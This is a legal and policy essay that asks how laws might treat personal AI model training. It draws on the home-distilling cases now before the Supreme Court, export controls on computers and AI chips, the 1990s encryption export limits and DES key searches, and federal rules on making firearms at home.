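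She would probably lose on the commerce power, but other parts of the Constitution might help her. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and agents generally need a warrant to search a house. However, no amendment protects a right to keep computers the way the Second Amendment protects a right to keep guns.

### Whiskey in the shed

Two lawsuits over home distilling have given the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider some of this. Federal law has banned distilling spirits at home, even for personal use, for more than 150 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth and Sixth Circuits Divided on Whether the Necessary and Proper Clause* (2026). The penalty is up to five years in prison.

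Congress passed the ban on home stills in the 1860s to protect its tax on spirits. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) cites a House committee's estimate that at least seven-eighths of all spirits were escaping the tax. Revenue officers were finding small stills in cellars and garrets, where inspection was hardest. Congress banned stills in homes because homes were hard to inspect, but the same difficulty is also a reason to leave personal computing out of AI rules.

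Scott McNutt, a member of the Hobby Distillers Association, legally makes fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wants to make spirits to drink. He, the association and three other members sued in Texas over the federal ban on home distilling. In July 2024 the trial judge ruled that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supported the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge found on the commerce question that federal alcohol law was not a comprehensive scheme for regulating the interstate spirits market, and that even if it were, the scheme could work without the ban. By that reasoning, Congress could more easily defend a limit on training AI at home if it were part of a full licensing system for AI than if it stood alone.

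No appeals court has reviewed that part of the ruling, because the government stopped defending the ban under the commerce power. On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck down the ban after considering only Congress's power to tax. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that banning home distilling reduces revenue because it prevents people from making spirits that could be taxed. She added that if Congress could ban anything people might hide from tax collectors, it could ban remote work. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, welcomed the decision but thought it mattered less because the court had not considered the commerce power.

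Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban against John Ream, an Ohio man who wants to distil whiskey at home. Judge Raymond Kethledge's opinion relied on the long history of evasion and on how easily people can hide a still in a house. Ream objected that the same reasoning would allow Congress to tax bread and outlaw home baking, but Kethledge answered that bakers have no such history of evasion.

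Hobbyists who train models have no such history either, and there is no federal tax on training for them to evade, so the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not easily extend to a ban on home training. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) cites an older case that is more worrying for them. In 1902 the Supreme Court upheld an absolute rule against putting anything but tobacco in taxed tobacco packages, and refused to require an exception for objects too small to affect the tax.

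The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear McNutt's case and had not ruled by early December. According to its docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), McNutt's side has until 13 January 2027 to file its brief. The only question in the government's petition is whether the ban is a necessary and proper means of collecting taxes. If the justices decide only that question, *Wickard* and *Raich* will stand whichever side wins.

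Ream has asked the Court to go further and overrule *Raich*, or at least narrow it. ALEC, which wrote the model Right to Compute Act, has filed an *Amicus Brief* in his case. In the Buckeye Institute's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), his lawyers say the government relied on *Raich* in the lower courts and then dropped it to keep the justices from reconsidering it. They also argue that the tax question cannot avoid *Raich*, because both of the government's theories depend on what counts as "necessary", and *Raich* set a very lenient standard for that. If the justices tightened that standard in a case about whiskey, Congress would also have to give better reasons for using its other powers to regulate what people do at home. That would apply to any future limit on training AI models there.

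## How do export controls treat small shipments and consumer machines?

Congress has undisputed power to regulate foreign trade, so export law raises few of the constitutional questions that home distilling does. American officials have also used it for decades to separate dangerous computers from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical limits for each, and anyone sending a listed item to certain countries needs a licence. The regulations still apply to American items once they are abroad, so a German company that resells an American chip may need a licence too.

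### A share of the value

Machines built outside the United States often contain American parts. Under the *de minimis* rule in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American export law usually doesn't apply to such a machine if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. Parts count as controlled if they would need a licence to be shipped to the same destination on their own. The limit is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, including North Korea.

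Suppose a German company sells a measuring instrument for $100,000. It contains $30,000 worth of American parts, of which only $18,000 worth would need a licence for India. The company has to calculate the controlled share itself. On a sale to India the share is 18%, so the company needs no American licence, provided no other rule applies. For North Korea, BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* also count American parts that are on no control list, which raises the share to 30%, three times the 10% limit for that country.

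For some items, the limit on controlled American content is zero. A foreign-made computer that exceeds a set speed and is going to a country of concern to BIS falls under the regulations if it contains even one controlled American processor.

The ordinary limit is a percentage, so it doesn't depend on a machine's total value. A $100 million machine can contain $25 million of controlled parts and stay exempt, while a $1,000 box with $300 of them is not exempt. Like Europe's one-third rule for people who modify AI models, the percentage doesn't go out of date as machines get faster. But a manufacturer can reduce the controlled share by adding expensive foreign parts. For the fastest computers, BIS uses an absolute number instead.

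### Small orders and suitcases

Exporters may send some controlled goods to approved countries without a licence if the order is within a value limit, which depends on the type of goods. Hamilton, in *The LVS License Exception*, gives the example of a category of computer equipment with a $5,000 limit.

An exporter might try to get around the limit by splitting one $20,000 order into four. BIS forbids this, and it also forbids exporters to "structure or adjust" orders to fit the limit. It caps what one customer may receive in a calendar year at twelve times the limit, or $60,000 in Hamilton's example, even if the goods pass through several middlemen. To enforce the ban on splitting, officials must show that the orders belonged together, but they can enforce the annual cap without evidence of what the exporter or customer intended.

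Because each customer has its own annual allowance, the limit does not prevent pooling. Forty robotics clubs could each order $5,000 of equipment and then lend it to one another. An exporter also cannot easily tell what a customer buys from its competitors. The control list avoids the problem for advanced AI chips by giving them no low-value allowance.

Travellers have an exemption based on purpose. According to eCFR's *Baggage (BAG)*, people leaving the United States may take "usual and reasonable" kinds and quantities of belongings for their own or their family's use, including equipment for a job or a hobby. They must own the belongings when they leave and must not intend to sell them. After a temporary trip, they must bring back whatever they haven't used up.

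The regulations don't define how many laptops are reasonable for a traveller to carry. One clearly is and forty clearly aren't, but a photographer with four should be ready to explain why. BIS does set limits for guns, allowing three firearms and 1,000 rounds of ammunition per trip. The rules are less certain for a traveller carrying a powerful desktop graphics card than for one carrying a laptop, because a separate section of the regulations restricts which exceptions people can use for the most advanced chips.

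### Limits measured in speed

In the 1990s, export officials faced a problem similar to the one AI legislators face now. A fast computer could help a government design nuclear weapons or break codes, but within a few years ordinary office machines were just as fast. Officials measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which engineers calculated from a machine's design rather than by testing it.

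In October 1995 President Clinton announced new limits on computer exports that varied by country. For about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, exporters would need a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers.

The administration relied partly on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The three researchers reasoned that a workable limit must be higher than the speed of machines that are too small, cheap and common to track, and lower than the speed that important military work requires. Once ordinary machines are fast enough for that work, no useful limit remains. They judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and expected that figure to reach 7,000 by 1997.

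In a 1998 report on the decision, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that the Stanford study had too little evidence that such machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The second criticism was more serious, because one end of the Stanford range depends on what the military work requires.

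In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to any of fifty countries. The president could raise that limit only after giving Congress 180 days' notice, which was too slow for the pace at which home computers were improving. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit, and Apple made an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

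The notification limit then rose five times in two and a half years:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Law of 1997 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That 95-fold increase was much faster than the improvement in single processors. The later increases were made in anticipation of business servers that combined many processors in one machine.

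Meanwhile, researchers had found that they could do a lot of computing without a fast machine. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working for NASA, built a system called Beowulf by linking sixteen ordinary PC processors with standard network equipment. Other laboratories copied the design, which needed only shop-bought parts and mostly free software. Since the export limits applied to each computer as sold, a buyer could import a hundred machines below the limit and connect them afterwards. In December 2000 GAO concluded, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, that controls on individual machines could not prevent countries of concern from linking them in this way.

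Linked PCs could not fully replace a supercomputer, because they did well on problems that divide into nearly independent parts but badly when the processors had to exchange results constantly, as they do in ordinary AI training. Still, GAO's objection applies to any threshold that counts machines one by one. In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure that weights different kinds of processor, which it still uses to decide which foreign-made computers get no *de minimis* allowance.

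### Total performance and density

Since October 2022, the main American limits on AI hardware have applied to chips and machines that contain them. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can usually process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length puts speeds at different lengths on one scale. The Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, just below the A100's TPP.

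In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with most of the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower connections. A year later BIS simplified the conditions in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropping the test of connection speed and adding one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

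BIS added performance density to its controls because companies could get around a limit on total performance alone. A company could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below the limit, and a customer could link them again in a data centre. Dividing the design doesn't lower its performance density, because performance and area fall together.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 faces the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. Three chips, each a third the size of an A100, would have the same density and a TPP of 1,664 each, so BIS would control all three. Four quarter-sized chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each, too low for these controls, but the customer would have to connect four times as many chips. BIS could have covered these too by removing the minimum of 1,600,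 but the density test might then have covered the small, dense chips in mobile phones.

The tests also apply to chips not usually thought of as AI hardware. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 products, including central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. It found that a CPU would need a licence if it exceeded the performance thresholds, regardless of what BIS had intended.

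### Designed or marketed

BIS treats a chip more leniently if its maker did not design or market it for data centres:

| Chip's performance | For data centres | For other uses, such as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence, but an exception is possible |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Not controlled as an AI chip |
| A band of lower performance or density | Licence, but an exception is possible | Not controlled as an AI chip |

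The RTX 4090, the gaming card from the 22-minute training run, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is over the limit. An exporter therefore needs either a licence or the exception to send one to China. To use the exception, the exporter must notify BIS, which can refuse. BIS's *15 CFR Part 740* still listed the exception in August 2026. To stay under the limit, Nvidia also made a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

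The phrase "designed or marketed" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because somebody has to interpret it. It concerns the manufacturer's plans, so a gaming card still counts as one wherever the buyer installs it. This spares ordinary owners from having to prove what they do with their computers, but a maker could describe a data-centre chip as something else. BIS now requires factories that make advanced chips to presume that certain designs are for data centres, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. A November 2026 rule gave the factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

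Nvidia makes a similar distinction by contract. A graphics card needs a driver, the software through which a computer controls it, and Nvidia's licence for its consumer drivers prohibits using them in data centres. The export rule depends on what the maker built the card for, not where it is used, so a company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards could comply with that rule and still break its contract with Nvidia.

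Nvidia has a commercial reason for the clause. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. Without some barrier, more businesses would buy the cheaper ones. Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. Its interest coincides with BIS's here, but the study warns that this could change if consumer cards became the only ones that American companies could sell in China.

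### Gaming cards by the million

IAPS wanted to know how much computing power China could gain through the consumer exemption. Its study, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, simulated three scenarios up to 2035:

- In the baseline, Chinese buyers import consumer GPUs legally and stay cautious enough to avoid provoking tighter controls.
- In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would react, and treated it as an upper bound.
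- With improved enforcement, they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

The study found that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number to roughly a third of that.

IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a consumer GPU in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Even so, the stockpile could repeat GPT-4's training quickly. Within five years it could train a model with as much compute as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading American companies, and would probably amount to a fifth or less of the computing power of the AI chips China makes itself.

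These are forecasts from simulations, and frontier computing capacity has grown since. IAPS compared its stockpile with training runs on tens of thousands of data-centre chips. At its ratio for 2025, a million gaming cards would equal about 330,000 data-centre chips, whereas Meta's Prometheus site alone has the capacity of about 760,000 H100s. A million cards would still provide substantial computing power for anyone who doesn't need to match the best models.

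The study has firmer evidence for activity on a smaller scale. It cites news reports that resellers were stockpiling gaming cards and that Chinese workshops were reconditioning them for AI work, adding memory or reshaping them to fit data-centre racks. Chinese workshops also salvage parts from cards that the controls do ban. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents visits to independent repair shops that salvaged valuable components from dead circuit boards and modified them by hand, work that can remove some of the differences between a gaming card and a data-centre card.

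IAPS advised BIS to keep the "designed or marketed" distinction for now, because chip designers can work around almost any technical definition and it knew of no proposed replacement that was good enough. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 to stay within the 2022 limits. IAPS hoped that BIS would eventually find a technical test. In the meantime, it suggested refusing the exception to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card that was highly suitable for large AI workloads. It also asked manufacturers to make gaming and data-center cards more different from each other.

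That advice would protect most owners of gaming computers, but it would make the exemption depend on how good the cards are at AI. People who train models at home choose a card for the same qualities that would lead BIS to restrict it.

### The rules in late 2026

The controls on China have become looser for some chips and tighter for access to chips elsewhere. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must still apply to export the H200 because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, but exceeding that limit is no longer enough for BIS to presume that it will refuse.

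One of the conditions caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. Splitting an order among many Chinese buyers doesn't avoid the cap, because it applies to all of their chips combined.

In May, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever those subsidiaries are located (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). The same rule applies to companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026) counts more than twenty such countries in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

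Until recently such companies could still rent chips in somebody else's data centre. A new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has restricted this since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. The rule makes exceptions by purpose as well as by amount, since it also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

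Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. A customer who rents eight H100s uses about 1% of that. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share their work as a unified whole. An operator could have avoided the cluster test in Executive Order 14110 by dividing chips between two sites. Here, that works only if the sites stay unconnected, which makes them much less useful for training one model. The usual *de minimis* allowance does not apply, so an operator can't avoid the controls by building the chips into a mostly foreign machine.

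A Chinese company might still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, none of which would see the other nine contracts. The company would not have one large cluster, but it could run ten medium-sized projects. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up rentals to be important subjects in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

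The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts American-owned companies there if the sellers report the sales. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced.

These rules don't limit what Americans may do with a gaming card at home, but they have begun to affect how they buy one. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that Micro Center, an American computer store chain, has asked buyers of the card for identification and a signed declaration that they will not export it. The policy also applied to a customer buying a complete PC with the card inside, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026).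 The paperwork follows federal guidance on keeping chips from being diverted abroad, though no federal rule appears to require the declaration.

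## What became of the limits on private encryption?

In the 1990s American officials also tried to separate ordinary encryption from the kind they treated as a weapon. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies needed it to do business over the internet and private people wanted it for their email, but foreign armies and criminals could use it too, and the government wanted to still be able to read their messages. The limits covered exports, like those on fast computers in the same years, so Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. Until the end of 1996 the State Department enforced most of these limits under its arms regulations. By early 2000 the government had given up most of the limits that affected private users.

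### Counting keys

A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, which is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. Anyone who has the scrambled message but not the key can try one value after another until the text becomes readable, which cryptographers call a brute-force search.

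Key length made an attractive legal threshold, because a manufacturer knows it exactly and an official can check it. It decided how easily a product could leave the country under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule that moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. (The bureau is now BIS.) The rule worked roughly like this:

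- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could pass a one-time review in seven days, after which exporters could treat it like other software.
- Products with keys of up to 56 bits could go abroad until the end of 1998, but only if the maker had an acceptable plan to develop "key recovery" products and showed every six months that it was keeping to the plan.
- Anything stronger, without key recovery, needed a licence for every country except Canada.

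Key recovery lets officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge or help. Makers could sell 56-bit products immediately if they promised the government this kind of access to later ones.

The bureau also denied encryption two exemptions that applied to other goods. Foreign products containing a small amount of American encryption got no *de minimis* exemption, and encryption software stayed under control even when it was publicly available. The bureau exempted printed source code, the text that programmers write, but controlled the same code on a floppy disk. It also reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

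### One copy in the luggage

Earlier that year, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1996) had let citizens and permanent residents take encryption abroad for their own use without a licence, except to certain barred countries. Travellers could take one copy of each program, which they had to keep with them or locked in their hotel room and bring home afterwards. They could not email it to themselves. They also had to keep a record of the trip for five years, certifying that they had no reason to believe anyone had copied the program. If somebody stole it, they had ten days after their return to tell the State Department.

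This exemption protected private use more deliberately than any American frontier AI law does. It was also nearly unenforceable, since copying a program leaves the original unchanged. When the Commerce Department took over, its exemptions for baggage and temporary exports replaced this one, and a 2003 amendment to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* expanded what travellers could take for personal use.

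### Idle computers

On 28 January 1997 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, published a set of encrypted messages and offered prizes for decrypting them. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, decrypted the message with a 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. It read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He announced the result in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997). He had used about 250 idle workstations on the university's network to test 100 billion keys an hour, so he found the key after trying about a third of the possible keys.

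On the same mailing list, Stewart (1997) wondered how soon somebody in the government would point out that a 56-bit key would take 65,000 times as long to break, or 26 years for a building full of computers. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that nobody adds more computers.

Rocke Verser, Matt Curtin and Justin Dolske added thousands. They organised a search over the internet for RSA's 56-bit key, which used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977 that banks still relied on. Curtin and Dolske (1998), in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, explain the method:

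1. A volunteer's computer asked a central server for a block of keys.
2. It tested them whenever it had nothing else to do, usually taking about half an hour of work per block.
3. It reported the result, with extra data that let the server check it had really done the search, and asked for another block.

One ordinary PC of the time tested about a million keys a second and would have needed some 2,300 years to try them all. At the peak, about 14,000 machines took part in a single day, and the project tested just under 7 billion keys a second. Over the whole project, the server recorded more than 78,000 internet addresses, which roughly indicates how many computers took part. The volunteers found the key in mid-June, after about three months. For most of that time, the server coordinating them was an old IBM machine on a 28.8-kilobit connection, the speed of a home modem. The organisers let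 only people in the United States and Canada download the program because they worried about the export rules.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine to search for DES keys by connecting an ordinary PC to an array of custom chips. According to the chip company Rambus, the machine had more than 37,000 search units. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second.

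In January 1999 the machine worked with nearly 100,000 PCs belonging to volunteers in a group called Distributed.Net. Together they found the right key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, and were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found it (EFF, 1999). Schear (1999), in *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins*, passed on a count in which the machine tested about 80 of every 220 keys, so the volunteers' PCs tested most of them.

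These searches discredited the export limits, without evading them, by showing how little protection the permitted products gave. A cap on key length could satisfy both the intelligence agencies and the banks only while there was some length that the agencies could search and nobody else could. Goldberg showed that this was no longer true of 40 bits, and within two and a half years the DES searches had shown the same for 56 bits.

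Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thought the pools did not threaten anyone's real messages, because such a large collaboration could not stay secret. He worried more about EFF's machine, since its owner could use it without anyone knowing. But Curtin and Dolske noted that an unscrupulous pool organiser could hide the search program in a virus and use people's computers without their knowledge.

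Diffie's argument is relevant to AI, because regulators would probably notice an open appeal for a hundred thousand graphics cards. But the searches are weak evidence that such a pool could train a large model. Each computer in a search could test its own keys without contacting the others, but computers that train one model together cannot work so independently.

### From strength to customers

The government relaxed its export limits in stages. In December 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration allowed keys of any length for several kinds of customer, including insurers, medical users and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. That month the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on 56-bit products and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The Bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*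 (2000) put that agreement into effect and went much further. The new rule, the Bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), let American companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, firms and other non-government customers.

It is hard to say how much of this the key searches caused. Exporters were also arguing about foreign competition, with EFF citing a count of 281 foreign products that already contained DES, and the government was defending the rules in court. But the searches did make it very difficult to keep telling customers that 56-bit keys were enough.

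The control list still covers encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, which describes almost every modern product, but two carve-outs exempt most of what private individuals use. The first is for mass-market products, broadly those that shops sell to anybody and that buyers can install without much help, and some of these require paperwork. The second is for published source code, though whoever publishes it must notify the government if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Both depend mainly on how a product is distributed, so a free messaging app can use very strong keys, while a system built to order for a foreign ministry may need a licence.

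For AI hardware, a mass-market test would exempt graphics cards sold in shops, much as the "designed or marketed" test does now. An exemption for published models would be riskier, because it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as soon as its developer posted it online. Officials had accepted that private people everywhere would have strong encryption, but legislators who think some models are too dangerous to release would not accept the same for those models.

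### Four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it or his academic paper about it. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

In May 1999 Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means requiring people to get permission before they speak or publish. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it restrained speech. It also found that the licensing system gave officials far too much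 freedom. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, they had no deadline once a case went to the president, and no court could review the result.

The government had argued that source code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer. The majority answered that speech is still protected when it is useful, but stressed that much software is not expressive. It also left open whether the Constitution protects object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, saying that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people want to use it rather than discuss it.

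Less than five months after Bernstein won, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, order of 30 September 1999). The government changed the regulations before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial judge. She ended it in July 2003, ruling that Bernstein lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue), according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

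Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, won a more modest ruling that was never withdrawn. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians communicate through scores that most people cannot read. Courts must still consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it, and national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the export rules passed this test, but sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules. Later courts have continued to cite the decision when treating code as speech.

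### Is a model speech?

Neither court considered AI models, and their reasoning can support either side. A researcher who posts a model's parameters (its weights) can argue that people in the field share results this way and let others check them. A law requiring the researcher to get permission first would be much like the licence required of Bernstein. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is therefore more vulnerable to this argument than the reports required by California's SB 53.

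The government could reply that weights resemble object code, because a computer runs them and nobody reads 1.7 billion numbers the way a programmer reads Snuffle. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but most people download a model to use it. Judge Nelson made the same point about encryption. Even if weights are speech, *Junger* would let a court uphold a restriction on them if the government had good evidence of danger.

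Training is further from speech than publishing is, since someone who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps it there has communicated nothing to anyone. The *Bernstein* majority accepted that a city may require building permits even from a newspaper building a printing plant, because such a law isn't aimed at expression. A licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP looks rather like a building permit, since it depends on the amount of computation rather than the model's output. A challenger could answer that nobody can publish a model without training it first. That argument would be stronger against a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cover many students and academics who train small models in order to publish them.

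A hobbyist is therefore safest under the EU's AI Act if he keeps his model to himself, but his best free-speech argument in an American court depends on sharing it. If he doesn't share it, he would do better to argue from privacy. The *Bernstein* majority suggested that limits on encryption might infringe people's right to keep their affairs private, and someone who trains a model on personal letters at home so that no company sees them could make a similar argument. But the judges did not decide that question, and their opinion is no longer law.

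### Copies and chips

Encryption was hard to contain partly because one copy abroad was enough to spread it. EFF published the design and software of its DES-cracking machine as a printed book because the export rules exempted print but could have made it a crime to put the same material online. The publisher, O'Reilly, announced that the book was easy to scan. A reader in another country could buy it legally and scan it to recover the controlled software.

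Chips can't be copied the way software can. Each additional H100 must be bought, and running a hundred thousand of them also requires a very large building and a great deal of electricity. A limit on large-scale computing could therefore work even though the limits on encryption failed.

The two cases also differ in demand. Anyone who banked online needed stronger encryption than the export rules freely allowed, so software companies, banks and their customers opposed the limits. Hardly any individual needs 10²⁶ FLOP. An AI threshold would meet the same kind of opposition only if legislators set it low enough to affect ordinary users, or left it in place until home computers could reach it.

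Controlling AI becomes much more like controlling encryption once training has finished, because a trained model is a file. Officials can count the chips in a data centre, but if an employee or thief posts the weights online, people can copy them as easily as they could copy the encryption program Snuffle.

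## How does firearms law treat what people make for themselves?

The encryption rules restricted only exports, so Americans were free to write and use any program at home. Federal gun law applies inside the country, but it also leaves most private making alone. A person who may lawfully own a gun can generally make one for personal use without a licence or a serial number, while anyone who makes guns as a business needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The exemption for personal use dates from a time when making a gun took a workshop and some skill, but people can now buy a kit or print many of the parts.

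### Engaged in the business

The Gun Control Act of 1968 makes it a crime to "engage in the business" of making, importing or dealing in firearms without a licence. Licensed businesses must keep records and generally check buyers' backgrounds, and manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number. Investigators use the numbers and records to trace guns they find at crime scenes.

According to ATF's (2015) ruling on machine shops, manufacturers are engaged in the business if they make guns as a regular trade, mainly for "livelihood and profit" from selling or distributing them. A woman who mills a hunting rifle and keeps it does not meet that test. The federal definition sets no limit on the number of guns, so the same is true if she makes ten rifles for herself.

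The test for dealers was similar until 2022, so a schoolteacher who traded guns at weekends could have argued that she needed no licence because teaching was her livelihood. That year Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, and a dealer now needs a licence if he repeatedly buys and resells guns "to predominantly earn a profit", whether or not he lives on the money. Lawmakers regulating AI models would have to make the same choice between livelihood and profit when deciding how to treat a man who fine-tunes models in the evening and sells copies for ten dollars each.

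In 2024 ATF issued a regulation to make the dealers' test more definite. It presumed that people were dealing if they repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them, or within a year if the guns were new or of the same make and model. Sellers could rebut the presumption with evidence. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule for the plaintiffs that June, objecting that such presumptions "flip the statute on its head" by making gun owners prove their innocence. An Alabama court ruled against ATF the next year.

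Under a new administration, ATF came to agree with much of this. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) proposed to repeal the presumptions and reported that its field offices knew of no civil case in which anyone had cited them. The Texas court went further and struck down the whole regulation on 12 June 2026. In August the court refused to leave parts of the regulation in effect, according to *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. ATF has appealed, according to Knighton's *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (2026). In mid-November, ATF's *Repeal* page still listed the replacement as a proposal.

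The statute applies in the meantime. In ATF's examples, a man who buys ten handguns of one model and starts selling them at a flea market three days later is dealing, even if he sells only two, while someone who sells two guns from a personal collection on separate occasions is not. Many real sellers fall between these clear cases. ATF tried to help them by setting dates and categories, but the attempt failed in court because Congress had not written any. If Congress exempted "personal" AI training and left a regulator to define the term, the regulator could have the same problem.

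### Most of a gun in a box

The law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself. For years companies sold unfinished ones, known as "80% receivers", which buyers could complete with common power tools. Some sold them in kits with the other parts. The sellers considered unfinished receivers not yet firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks.

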